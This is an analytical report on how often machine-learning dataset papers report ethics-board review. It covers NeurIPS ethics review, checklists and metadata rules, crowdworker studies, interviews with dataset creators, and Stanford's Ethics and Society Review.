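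University papers had 52 mentions of an ethics review in 7,730 papers (0.7%), and company papers had 1 in 841 (0.1%). At the universities' rate, companies would have had five or six. Santy and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, suggest that companies may collect less data from outsiders, or that the data may be collected by a separate team that the research paper never mentions. If the second explanation is right, a count of papers would not show whether a company's dataset had been reviewed.

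### Papers that paid people for data

In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) counted only papers whose authors had obtained new data from crowdworkers hired through online platforms, which excluded most of the irrelevant papers. They searched papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, for words such as "annotator" and "Mechanical Turk", then read the papers they found. For comparison, they used papers mentioning Mechanical Turk from Springer's AI and psychology journals and from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. They counted a paper as mentioning a review board even if it said only that the study was exempt.

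They also noted which papers had workers do a behavioural task, in which the researchers study the workers themselves. The last column below gives the totals minus those papers.

| Where published | Papers with crowdworkers | Mention a board | With a behavioural task | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2018–21 | 143 | 15 (10%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 5 of 121 (4%) |
| ICLR, 2018–22 | 128 | 6 (5%) | 0 of 9 | 3 of 95 (3%) |
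| Springer AI journals, 2018–21 | 275 | 30 (11%) | 23 of 95 (24%) | 7 of 180 (4%) |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 28 (42%) | 23 of 49 (47%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Springer psychology, 2021 | 268 | 193 (72%) | 186 of 254 (73%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |

(The last two ICLR figures leave out 2022.)

How often papers mention an ethics board varies with the kind of task. At NeurIPS, nearly half of the papers that studied their workers mentioned one, compared with 4% of those that only had workers label, write or judge something. This fits the distinction between information about workers and information that only comes from them.

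But the task can't fully explain the difference. Among papers with no behavioural task, 15 of 396 (4%) in the three AI rows mentioned a review board, compared with 12 of 31 (39%) at CHI and in psychology. That gap is too wide to put down to chance, even though the second group is small. Hawkins and Mittelstadt draw a similar conclusion from the behavioural papers, where most of the AI venues also fall well behind psychology.

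The figures by employer resemble those for language research. Among the AI papers, university teams mentioned a review board in 42 of 307 (14%), company teams in 1 of 47 (2%), and teams that mixed different kinds of institution in 5 of 188 (3%). The mixed teams' rate is much closer to the companies' than to the universities', which suggests that having a university author is not enough to bring in a university's board. This may be because the company partner usually hires the workers. Hawkins, who worked at DeepMind during the study, and Mittelstadt are wary of blaming companies for the overall gap with psychology, since the universities' 14% is far below psychology's 72%.

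None of the 61 NeurIPS papers from 2018 and 2019 mentioned an ethics review, but 15 of the 82 from 2020 and 2021 did (18%). By then, the conference had begun asking authors about ethics.

These figures are not specific to dataset papers. In about 70% of the NeurIPS and ICLR papers, workers evaluated something, often a model's output, and the authors may not have planned to release a dataset. Hawkins and Mittelstadt also excluded papers that only reused older crowdsourced data.

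### Ethical disclosures and datasheets at NeurIPS

*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent study of dataset papers, covers 238 papers from the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track: all 73 dataset papers from 2021, all 85 from 2022, and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023. It records where the data came from, how the creators distributed it, what licence they chose and whether they made an ethical disclosure, but it does not count reviews by ethics boards.

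Ninety-six papers (40%) included an ethical disclosure. Some creators said they would remove faces and number plates before release. Others warned that their data came from a single hospital or region, or that users might overinterpret it. A disclosure doesn't require outside review, so the 40% doesn't measure how often ethics boards reviewed these datasets.

The share of papers with a datasheet was 48% in 2021, 62% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. These may be underestimates, because Wu and colleagues looked for datasheets only in the material submitted to the conference. The standard datasheet includes a question about whether an ethics review took place, but Wu and colleagues recorded only whether a datasheet existed, not the answers in it. The 130 or so datasheets in the sample may well hold better evidence on review than any of the published counts.

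Even a tally of the answers would need a suitable denominator, because the 238 papers include datasets about biology and banking as well as people. In 41 papers, researchers instructed participants or otherwise intervened while collecting the data, and in 41, some of which may be the same papers, crowdworkers annotated it. An ethics board would be most likely to have been involved in these papers.

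Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, read fewer papers from the same track and years but marked them in more detail. They judged the documentation of 60 datasets on 18 points, each with a minimum standard and a standard of excellence. They used the first 30 datasets to develop and test the marking scheme, and two reviewers then marked each of the other 30.

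In that final group, fewer than 20% earned full or partial marks for excellence on ethics. Papers that discussed informed consent tended to do so only as much as ethics checklists required. The main results don't include a separate figure for board review, so a dataset creator who had a board's approval but reported little else about ethics could be among the low scorers.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also report that the use of datasheets and similar structured documents fell from 80% in 2021 to 50% in 2023. With about ten datasets from each year, that is a difference of three datasets, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues found no such fall in their larger sample. But neither study found steady improvement. In the smaller study, the typical dataset met 78% of the minimum standards in 2021 and 61% in 2023.

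### How many reviews go unreported

A creator can obtain a board's approval and never mention it, so the share of datasets with a reported review can be lower than the share that a board reviewed. To estimate the share reviewed for vision datasets, we can divide the reported 5% by a guess at the fraction of reviewed datasets whose creators mention the review.

| Share of reviewed datasets whose creators mention the review | Estimated share reviewed | Range from sampling error alone |
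|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| Three-quarters | 7% | 3% to 15% |
| Half | 10% | 4% to 22% |
| A quarter | 20% | 9% to 45% |

Boards could have reviewed half of the datasets only if nine out of ten creators with a review did not report it.

Santy and colleagues consider it highly unlikely, based on their own experience and conversations with others, that anyone who has been through the approval process would fail to mention it. The visualisation researchers are much less willing to infer anything from a missing statement, and had faced questions about whether their own work had approval.

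Psychology papers offer a rough check on how often ethics reviews go unreported. Springer tells researchers who study human participants to state that an ethics committee approved or exempted the work, and 72% of the psychology papers mentioned a board. If all of those studies had gone to a board, 28% of the papers would have omitted the review despite the policy. If papers on vision datasets omitted reviews at the same rate, the estimate would rise from 5% to 7%.

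Machine-learning researchers had fewer instructions to report ethics reviews for most of the period, so they may well have left more of them out. The true share of datasets reviewed could plausibly be 10% or even 20%, but it seems unlikely that most were reviewed without the papers mentioning it. None of the studies asked the datasets' creators.

### Why the share of all papers is misleading

The 0.8% figure for language research is the easiest to misuse because it is a share of all papers, including many that present a new algorithm or test an existing model and have no reason to mention a review board. If researchers published more papers like these, the percentage would fall even if dataset creators changed nothing.

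At ACL 2020, a leading language conference, Santy and colleagues examined 42 papers in the track for resources and evaluation, where many new datasets appear. One of them, or 2.4%, had sought a board's approval. The rate across all the conference's papers was 1.7%, which is close only by coincidence, since most of the approvals were for papers in other tracks. The track held 5.4% of the accepted papers, so assuming that all the approvals belonged to it would give a rate of nearly a third (1.7 divided by 5.4). The track is also an imperfect base for measuring dataset papers, because some of its papers evaluate systems without creating a dataset, and some new datasets appear elsewhere.

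Comparisons between fields have the same problem. In 2019 and 2020, about 35% of CHI papers used one of the search phrases, compared with less than 2.5% at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference. But more than 65% of CHI papers include a study of users, so the gap partly reflects how often researchers in each field meet the people they study. If every mention at CHI came from a paper with a user study, at most about 54% of those papers used one of the phrases.

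Datasets that contain people, the base Scheuerman and colleagues used, are better for judging dataset creators, and papers that hired crowdworkers are better for judging how researchers treat data workers. Measuring compliance would mean counting only the datasets that the rules required a board to review. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would be hard from published papers, which often don't say who funded the work or whether the researchers could identify the people in the data.

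### Why a new count would need more than a word search

Repeating the language study's method today would give wrong results for many papers. Authors who submit to NeurIPS now fill in a checklist that they print with the paper, and one of its headings contains the words "Institutional review board (IRB)". *KNN Implementation Details Can Dramatically Change Performance* (2026) is about an algorithm for finding similar items in data. Its entry under that heading is "N/A", with the explanation that the work does not involve research on human subjects, but a search for "review board" or "IRB" would still count the paper.

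Counting the answers instead of the words would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because a "Yes" doesn't show who did the review. *HABIT* (2026), which introduces a dataset for training robots to work around people, answers "Yes". Its justification describes an internal review by three people: the project's principal investigator, an ethics reviewer from outside the data collection team, and a data security reviewer. They signed a record covering six categories of risk, which is more than many creators do. But a US ethics board would not let the head of a project help review it, and a reader who saw only the "Yes" would probably assume the review was more independent.

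An "N/A" can mislead in the other direction, by hiding an earlier review. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026) uses public collections of de-identified medical images. Its checklist answer is "N/A" because the researchers collected no new patient data and the original creators had released the images under their own ethical approvals. Counting answers would group this paper with the one about the algorithm, although boards had apparently reviewed the collection of the images, but not necessarily their new use.

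A useful new count would start with datasets that contain data about people or depend on paid workers. Researchers would read each paper, checklist and datasheet, and record who did any ethics review, whether the reviewers approved the work or found it exempt, and whether they looked at the collection, the labelling, the release or a later use. Researchers would also ask a sample of the creators who mention no review whether they had one.

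## What changed when conferences asked for ethics information

NeurIPS tried out an ethics review of submitted papers in 2020. Around then, authors who had hired crowdworkers began to mention ethics boards in their NeurIPS papers. More researchers may have sought board review, or they may have sought it as often as before and started reporting it. The conference has kept adding rules: a checklist for authors in 2021, a Code of Ethics in 2023, compulsory Croissant files for datasets in 2025 and compulsory responsible-AI metadata in 2026. Each rule took effect for everyone it covered at once, so researchers can compare submissions from before and after the rule but have no comparison group.

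### How NeurIPS ethics review works

The reviewers who judge a paper's technical quality also decide whether it needs ethics review. They tick a box on the review form if they have a concern. The area chair, who manages the reviews for a group of papers, can flag a paper too. The organisers then send flagged papers to ethics reviewers, who are volunteers with expertise in areas such as privacy, law or fairness. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers that year and assigned two to each flagged paper.

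Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), an ethics reviewer should decide whether a flagged ethical problem exists. The reviewer also looks for problems that nobody flagged, judges whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risks, and can suggest further steps. The authors don't have to remove a risk completely.

At NeurIPS, the ordinary programme committee, not the ethics reviewers, decides whether to accept a paper, and it rejects papers over ethics only in rare cases of gross violation, according to the conference's call for volunteers (NeurIPS, 2026). The conference does not publicly label flagged papers, and an ethics review becomes public only if an accepted paper's authors choose to publish it. Readers of an accepted dataset paper therefore usually can't tell whether an ethics reviewer saw it.

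The review also comes late. For the 2026 conference, authors had to submit full papers by 6 May, and NeurIPS (2026) required any new dataset to be available to reviewers by then. The main period for ethics reviews began on 6 July. If the hypothetical lab with 200,000 night-time photographs had submitted a paper, it would have downloaded the pictures and paid its labellers at least two months before an ethics reviewer read about them. The reviewer could still suggest blurring faces or restricting access, but it would be too late for the lab to ask people before collecting the photographs.

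In 2021, when ethics reviewers found a problem, they often asked only for more discussion in the paper. The organisers made acceptance of eight papers conditional on changes, and all eight were accepted. They rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically make the changes before the final version was due. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%).

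The organisers at first left the new datasets track out of the 2021 ethics review process, although, as Bengio and colleagues point out, many ethical problems come from data. After they added it, reviewers flagged ten of its papers, and the track rejected one partly over ethics. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail about the following year. Of 81 flagged dataset papers, 31 had confirmed problems. The ethics chairs rated two of these as minor, 25 as serious, and four as severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track's chairs made the final decisions, which the paper doesn't report.

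Questions about ethics boards came up several times in 2022, but the organisers did not require anyone to use one, because access to boards varies widely between countries. This is a fair reason not to require board approval from every author, but a weaker one for exempting authors whose universities have a board.

### Do fewer flags mean better conduct?

NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of papers flagged had fallen that year from 4.37% to 3.77%. The organisers were especially pleased that the datasets track had fewer flags even though submissions had more than doubled. They thought the trends showed that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The share rose the next year, according to a fact sheet by NeurIPS (2024).

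| Year | Main track | Datasets track | Both tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 265 of 9,122 (2.9%) | 10 flagged | Not comparable |
| 2022 | 362 of 10,411 (3.5%) | 112 of 447 (25.1%) | 474 of 10,858 (4.37%) |
| 2023 | 395 of 12,345 (3.2%) | 107 of 976 (11.0%) | 502 of 13,321 (3.77%) |
| 2024 | Not given | Not given | 958 of 17,491 (5.48%) |

The rate of ethics flags rose in 2024, which would mean that researchers had begun to care less about ethics if a falling rate means that they care more. Reviewers flag papers in the datasets track more often, and that track had grown to 1,820 papers, but its growth explains little of the rise. Had each track kept its 2023 rate, reviewers would have flagged about 700 papers, or 4.0%. They flagged 958, which is closer to the roughly 1,000 that the 2022 rates would have produced. NeurIPS does not appear to have published a count for 2025 or 2026.

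The 2022 figures are also uncertain. In autumn 2022, Luccioni and colleagues counted 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A year later, the conference gave the 2022 figures as 362 and 112. On the earlier count, the datasets track's rate in 2022 was 18%, so its fall in 2023 was considerably smaller than on the later count.

Most of those 81 flags were false alarms. The 31 papers with confirmed problems were about 7% of the track's submissions. If the same 7% had problems in 2023, and reviewers raised fewer false alarms, the flag rate could have dropped to 11% without any dataset creator behaving differently. False alarms are also common at ACL, the language conference, where reviewers flagged 391 papers in 2024 and the ethics chairs decided that 75 needed a full ethics review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

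Reviewers also miss problems. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both, about 13% of each committee's total. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the flags do carry some information. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for certain keywords and found more papers with ethical problems that nobody had flagged.

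Even the specialists disagreed on whether there was a problem in 26% of the papers with two ethics reviews, based on percentages given by Bengio and colleagues. Both reviewers saw a problem in about 39%, and neither did in 35%.

Changes to the review form affect the numbers as well. These are the issues that reviewers named in flagged main-track papers:

| Issue | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
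| Harmful applications or impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Privacy and security, including consent | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Research practice, including ethics boards | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| "I don't know" | – | 38 | Option removed |
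| No issue named | – | 80 | Not allowed |

Between 2022 and 2023 the number of flagged papers rose by 9%, but the number of times reviewers named one of the seven issues rose by 81%, from 295 to 535. Much of this difference is probably due to a change in the review form. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without giving a reason, and in 2023 they had to give at least one. Reviewers also named problems with research practice, the category that includes missing board approval, twice as often in 2023, although the organisers saw signs of improvement that year.

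The instructions to reviewers have since changed too. In 2025 NeurIPS told them to flag "any questionable papers". For the 2026 datasets track, now called Evaluations and Datasets, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to flag a paper only if it seems to raise an ethical issue and they are not confident that they can judge the issue or suggest a remedy. A reviewer who spots an obvious privacy problem and knows how to fix it should put that in the ordinary review. This is a sensible use of the specialists' time, but the number of papers flagged in 2026 would partly reflect how unsure the reviewers felt.

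The organisers' reading may still be right about some dataset creators, but the flags are not enough to confirm it. Ethics reviewers could measure this better by reading a random sample of dataset papers each year, flagged or not, and applying the same criteria every time.

### Consent, or an explanation

The Code of Ethics that NeurIPS adopted in April 2023 covers both public datasets and companies' private ones. Authors who create a dataset from real people's data should get those people's explicit consent "or explain why they were unable to do so". This goes further than the US rules, which usually require nothing from someone who scrapes public photographs. But the Code doesn't specify what counts as an adequate explanation, and almost anyone who scrapes data from 30,000 strangers could write that they had no practical way to contact them.

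The Code separately requires review when researchers or their technical system interact directly with people. They must go through whatever process their institution has, such as an ethics board. If no formal process exists, they can use an "equivalent informal process", such as review by peers or an internal committee. Scraping involves no direct interaction, so the Code does not require review for it, which is the same gap as in the US rules.

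The Code also requires researchers to pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage. NeurIPS reserves the right to reject work that breaks any of these rules.

Authors report on ethics review in a checklist attached to their papers. In question 15, they give a single answer of "Yes", "No" or "N/A" to whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers told participants about those risks, and whether the researchers obtained approval from an ethics board or an equivalent review. Because the question is literally about what the paper describes, an author who wrote in the paper that no board had approved the study could reasonably answer "Yes".

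Peer reviewers have little chance of checking the answer. To keep submissions anonymous, the checklist instructs authors to leave out the name of the institution that carried out the review, so peer reviewers can't look up or contact the board that approved the work.

The 2026 instructions go further for submissions to the datasets track that are mainly studies of people using or testing AI systems. Peer reviewers must check that the authors have provided documents showing approval from an ethics board or an equivalent, and confirmation that they paid participants fairly. If a submission is mainly a new dataset, even one of people's faces, the mandatory checks cover its Croissant file, its responsible-AI metadata, anonymity, and whether reviewers can download it, but not evidence of ethics review.

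### What authors answered in 2026

"N/A" can mean that a paper has nothing to do with people, as with the one about a search algorithm, or that earlier researchers had obtained approval for the data. It can also mean that people took part and no board was involved. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of image search in which the user supplies a picture and a written change to it. Nine people judged whether 4,741 of the test questions made sense. The checklist answer is "N/A", and the explanation is that this was minimal-risk internal research for which the team obtained no formal approval or equivalent. The cited appendix describes the annotators and the public data but does not mention approval.

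The answer is probably right. The nine were co-authors and research colleagues judging the quality of the questions, so the information they gave was not about themselves.

*HABIT*, the dataset for training robots to work around people, is a harder case. It contains 164 hours of video from sessions in which a person shared a table with a two-armed robot. About ten people appear in it, all full-time employees of the authors' institution. The team answered "Yes" based on the signed internal review by three people, which the team describes as an equivalent approval that the Code of Ethics explicitly permits.

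The review was better in several ways than anything the conference could offer. It took place before filming began, when the team could still change its plans. The signed record covers physical safety, discomfort, hygiene, exposure of identifiable data, pressure to take part, and data security. The team will provide it and the consent form on request. Participants had an emergency stop button and a 15-minute rest after every 45 minutes of work. They signed a form explaining that strangers could copy and redistribute the video and that the team could not recall downloaded copies.

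The team also blurred everyone's face, although participants had agreed to the release of identifiable video. It then retrained one of its robot-control models on the blurred video, and the success rate on each of six tasks changed by no more than one trial in 20. Creators sometimes defend identifiable data as necessary for research, and a comparison like this is an easy way to test that claim.

But all three reviewers had ties to the project or its institution. The one described as independent was a senior leader from outside the data collection team, who was also the person participants could complain to if they felt pressured. The written guarantee that refusing would not affect anyone's job is worth having, but an employee might hesitate to rely on it if that meant complaining to a senior manager. An outside board would probably have paid particular attention to the risk of pressure on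 employees, because staff are easy to recruit and may find it hard to refuse.

It is also unclear whether the Code allows this substitution. The Code permits an informal process where no formal one exists. All six authors list an organisation called Config as an affiliation, and five also list KAIST, a Korean university. The ethics statement doesn't explain why no university board reviewed the project.

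### Compulsory Croissant files

In 2025 NeurIPS made Croissant files, which are machine-readable descriptions of datasets, compulsory for the datasets track. Croissant's responsible-AI extension, which has fields for topics such as bias and sensitive information, stayed optional. The track received 1,995 submissions, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). In a later post on the results, NeurIPS reported that most accepted papers had the required metadata. Among initial submissions, 11.9% lacked licence information, 4.9% lacked a description of the dataset and 3.5% lacked a web address. Use of the responsible-AI extension was minimal.

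This looks like good evidence that authors fill in the required fields and skip the rest. It's the closest thing to a controlled comparison in these records, because the same authors were completing the same file in the same year. But the required fields were also much less work, because hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate them automatically, while authors have to write the responsible-AI entries themselves. Some of the difference may therefore come from convenience, and making the extension compulsory doesn't reduce the work of completing it.

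The organisers also surveyed authors and reviewers. Of the 851 authors who replied, 63% thought the new hosting and metadata rules were effective in raising standards. Of the 155 reviewers who replied, 69% found the automatic reports on each dataset's metadata useful, and 77% found the datasets easy to access. However, 11% had judged the dataset from the paper alone, without inspecting the data directly. The true figure may well be higher, because fewer than 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, and those who did were probably more conscientious than average.

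Inspecting a dataset's files would not answer every ethics question. For example, a reviewer who looks through a face dataset can find pictures of children, insulting labels or a name left in by mistake, but cannot tell whether the people pictured agreed to be included.

NeurIPS made the responsible-AI metadata compulsory for 2026. Its hosting guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) list eight required fields: limitations, biases, personal or sensitive information, suitable uses, social impact, whether the data is synthetic, which datasets it came from, and how the creators collected, processed and labelled it. No field is specifically for consent or approval by an ethics board, though more detailed guidance mentions ethics review for medical data. Papers can be rejected for omitting the fields, and reviewers should report empty or placeholder text to the area chair.

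Vanschoren and colleagues announced the requirement on 4 May 2026, the day abstracts were due and two days before the full-paper deadline. By then, almost everyone submitting a dataset must have finished collecting it, so the rule could change how they described their 2026 datasets but hardly how they made them. Any effect on collection should first appear in datasets that people began after learning of the rule, many of which won't reach the conference until 2027 or later.

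No figures on compliance with the 2026 rule seem to be public yet. The track's organisers rejected, without full review, submissions that clearly failed to provide a valid Croissant file, but haven't said how many. *HABIT*, for example, has a Croissant file that covers limitations, biases, sensitive information, uses, social impact and provenance. A high completion rate would not be surprising, because authors risk rejection if they leave the fields blank. To find out whether data collection had improved, someone would have to compare consent records, workers' pay and the data itself in datasets begun before and after the rule.

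### Withdrawn datasets and the computer-vision conferences

Kellenberger's *About Datasets* explains computer-vision conferences' own dataset policy by answering authors' questions. One answer covers popular public datasets that may not have had an ethics board's approval. Authors who use such a dataset are "encouraged to discuss the situation", for instance by explaining why they had no better alternative. They don't have to find out whether a board approved it, and the answer doesn't suggest that they would lose their place at the conference if they said nothing.

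The policy is firmer about availability. Authors who want credit for a new dataset must have it ready for release when they submit the final paper. This helps other researchers check results, but it does not help the people pictured, and it adds pressure to release sensitive datasets. NeurIPS explicitly makes an exception for such data and lets creators limit access to approved users where ethics or the public interest requires it.

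Some datasets have been withdrawn by their creators, including DukeMTMC-ReID and MS-Celeb-1M, which both contain images of people. The NeurIPS Code allows the use of withdrawn datasets only for audits or critical assessment. The vision conferences' policy is slightly looser, and also allows it if authors explain in detail why they need the data, for example because they cannot make a fair comparison any other way. Withdrawn datasets stay in use partly because researchers often compare new methods on old data, expecting reviewers to demand it. The vision policy forbids reviewers to require a comparison on a withdrawn dataset.

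The use of withdrawn datasets is also one of the few kinds of conduct a conference could measure directly, because papers name their datasets and organisers can search for those names. NeurIPS ran such a search in 2021 and found papers using withdrawn datasets that reviewers had not flagged. In 2022 it gave authors and reviewers a list of these datasets. If it repeated the search every year and published the totals, readers could see whether use fell after the list appeared and again after the Code took effect. Neither NeurIPS nor the vision conferences appear to publish such a count.

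## What dataset creators and ethics boards say about why review is rare

Most dataset creators encounter conference rules after they have collected their data. To learn what happens earlier, researchers have interviewed dataset creators and ethics board members. The interviews explain fairly well why datasets get little scrutiny of any kind, but they explain less about ethics boards in particular, because the two main studies of creators were about other topics.

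### Whom the researchers asked

Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed 18 dataset creators for about an hour each between July and September 2022. They started from the most cited current datasets. Their interviewees had worked on collections such as LAION-5B, which links to billions of captioned web images, and C4, a large body of web text that a Google team filtered to train a language model. The questions covered each dataset's origins, use, upkeep and retirement. Most interviewees worked at universities or non-profits, and company employees were generally reluctant to take part.

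In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people from universities and companies who had each built at least one dataset intended to be fair, by their own definition. In the interviews, held between November 2023 and March 2024, the researchers asked how participants defined fairness, how they collected their data, and what difficulties and trade-offs they met. The participants probably care more about ethics than the average dataset creator, so an obstacle that stopped them would likely stop others sooner. Sony Research funded the study, and several of its authors worked at Sony AI.

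Neither paper lists ethics boards among its interview topics. The creators gave reasons for compromising on care, fairness and checking, but applying those reasons to the decision not to seek a review is an inference.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) covers the ethics boards' side. The institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, worked with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute to hold workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions and to interview eight experts. This evidence is not fully independent of the counts of published papers, because Hawkins and Mittelstadt, who counted the crowdworker papers, both took part in the workshops or interviews, and Hawkins also reviewed the report.

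### Credit, cost and delay

Creators say that work on data earns them little credit. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that "data is kind of a second-class citizen in ML research", and another had never heard teammates discuss whether a dataset had to be fair. A creator of C4 told Orr and Crawford that none of the team's nine members was "the dataset person". Scheuerman and colleagues analysed computer-vision papers and found that researchers also valued work on models above work on data. But nobody in these studies said that they would have gone to an ethics board if datasets had brought them more credit.

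Money and time came up in both sets of interviews. A creator of IKEA Assembly, a collection of videos of people putting furniture together, wanted a better balance of men and women but lacked the money and time to achieve it. The team kept the footage it already had, in which men were overrepresented. Other creators mentioned conference deadlines and the fear that a rival would publish first. One curator offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label X-rays and other scans and still struggled to recruit them. Another spent two years downloading material by hand because the source did not allow scraping. These expenses and delays came from careful collection rather than ethics review, but a board that asked for consent or better pay would add to them.

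The most direct complaint about delay comes from companies. People who had set up ethics reviews in industry told the Ada Lovelace Institute that traditional boards can be too cumbersome and slow for product development. McAuley, who created the Amazon Reviews dataset, told Orr and Crawford that corporate researchers also find it slow and political to get permission to use internal data. As an outsider, he guessed that people at Amazon probably used his public dataset while they waited. If he is right, strict rules for customers' data push researchers towards public data that may have had no review at all.

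### Too large to check

A creator of C4, possibly the same one (the interviews are anonymous), said, "At some point, the dataset becomes too large to audit", especially by hand. According to Orr and Crawford, creators rarely looked at the data they put into training sets, and some expected quantity to outweigh the bad material. Users encourage this reliance on quantity; one curator doubted that people would train models on a fair dataset unless it was very large.

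A dataset's size is not a convincing reason to skip ethics review, though it is one for not inspecting every page or picture. A board reads a plan, and a plan to scrape five billion images need not be longer than one to scrape five thousand.

A creator can also check a random sample. If a sample of 3,000 images includes none of a certain kind, the creator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 images in the collection are of that kind. In a collection of five billion, though, that could still be up to about five million images. Sampling is good for estimating how common a problem is, but it can't rule out rare material that is very harmful. One of the curators mentioned a widely used dataset in which people had found links to child sexual abuse images.

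### Responsibility passed to someone else

Many creators placed responsibility for their datasets with lawyers, users or the people who had published the data earlier. A creator of YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photos and videos, said the team could publish the material because its uploaders had licensed it under Creative Commons. A creator of TweetEval, a set of language tests assembled from existing datasets, said the team had not checked for bias because most of those datasets were already published. The engineer responsible for Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, saw no practical way to enforce its terms of use.

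Vendors make ethics review harder. Some curators hired data workers through vendors that would not reveal who the workers were. One curator believed the pay was fair but could not give an ethics board exact figures, because the vendor kept them confidential. Another used a platform whose design prevented workers from giving feedback directly.

Some of these stated reasons sound like excuses. McAuley was unusually frank. He called consent and privacy real concerns for scraped datasets, but said that his team had not thought much about them and might never have made the dataset if it had.

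### Lawyers, written records and buyers

Company lawyers strongly influenced what creators released. Google's legal department let the C4 team publish instructions for rebuilding its dataset from public sources, but not the dataset itself. Other creators had to publish links to images instead of the images. Zhao and colleagues interviewed one curator who consulted an intellectual property lawyer about what the team could store, and another who learned that French privacy law prevented the release of a clinical dataset. In these cases, fear of liability led creators to lawyers, who mainly ask what the law allows and whether anyone might sue. Those questions leave out harms that are legal.

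A narrower claim is that creators avoid ethics review because it leaves a written record that someone could use against them. The evidence for this is weak. Zamir, who worked on two vision datasets, said that peer reviewers copy a paper's stated limitations into their reasons for rejecting it, but this concerns rejection rather than a lawsuit. The lawyers' advice to drop compliance questions from datasheets fits the claim better, but it was about a form, not a review. Neither interview study reports a creator saying they avoided review for this reason. Few people with that motive would admit it to an interviewer, though, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence against the claim.

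One curator described "fighting" clients who saw no reason to care about the last 1% of their customers when a model worked for the other 99%, though that dispute was about accuracy for small groups, not consent or review. A creator of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, said that users kept asking for more information about the people in it. These accounts suggest that demand for data does little to encourage ethics review and may work against privacy. But both come from data suppliers, and neither study was designed to find out what buyers require.

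### Inside the ethics boards

Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops described boards of unpaid volunteers with too many applications and too little time. Several called the job thankless. Members often lacked knowledge of AI methods, the field where researchers would apply them, or both. They found it hard, for example, to tell whether data was truly anonymous. This matters because some boards do not require review if researchers anonymise the data after collecting it.

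Boards also disagree with one another. The institute cites a 2011 survey of research on US boards, which found that some boards had approved projects unconditionally while others had heavily restricted or rejected similar ones.

Boards' lack of expertise explains poor reviews better than rare ones, since most datasets never reach a board. It could still make reviews rarer indirectly. Researchers who expect an arbitrary decision have little reason to volunteer for review, and overworked board members have little reason to ask for a wider remit.

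Company committees seemed better resourced, and some considered effects on society as well as on research participants. One returned to projects at several stages, including after publication. Another organisation gave its researchers a list of public datasets they could not use because of doubts about consent or privacy. But none of the participating company committees included an outside expert or a member of the public, and some company boards can only give advice. The institute found no company that had published its review criteria, and it warns that companies' accounts of their own procedures are hard to verify, so outsiders have no good way to judge a company's internal review of a dataset.

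### Stanford makes funding depend on review

Stanford tried changing the incentives. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) covers harms to society that ordinary ethics boards leave out, and researchers cannot receive a grant from one large AI funding programme until they have completed it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of the scheme, which they designed and ran. It works as follows:

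1. Applicants attach a statement, usually of about a page, on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They must also explain which design decisions will reduce those risks.
2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit and passes on the ones it wants to support.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most difficult cases.
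4. The panel recommends funding or sends the proposal back with questions, which the researchers answer in writing or at a meeting.
5. The funding programme makes the final decision.

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' forms tend to ask about public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention possible harms.

The ESR panel sent back all six large proposals and 10 of the 35 small ones (39% of the total), but eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the small proposals, panellists raised a risk the applicants had not mentioned. An obvious issue for scraped datasets is the use of public data without the knowledge of the people who produced it. None of the 35 applicants mentioned this in their statements, and panellists raised it only twice.

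One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. In its statement, the team recognised that oppressive employers might misuse the sensors but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting, the team explained how it would protect the data and promised to describe its privacy measures in every paper. The panel accepted this, although a description in a paper would not stop an employer from building a version without those measures.

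Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey afterwards, and 58% of the respondents said the process had influenced the design of their project. (The published percentages fit about 26 respondents, so this would be 15 people.) All respondents were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those whose proposals had not been sent back would do so only if they had to. The burden seems to have been modest. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology.

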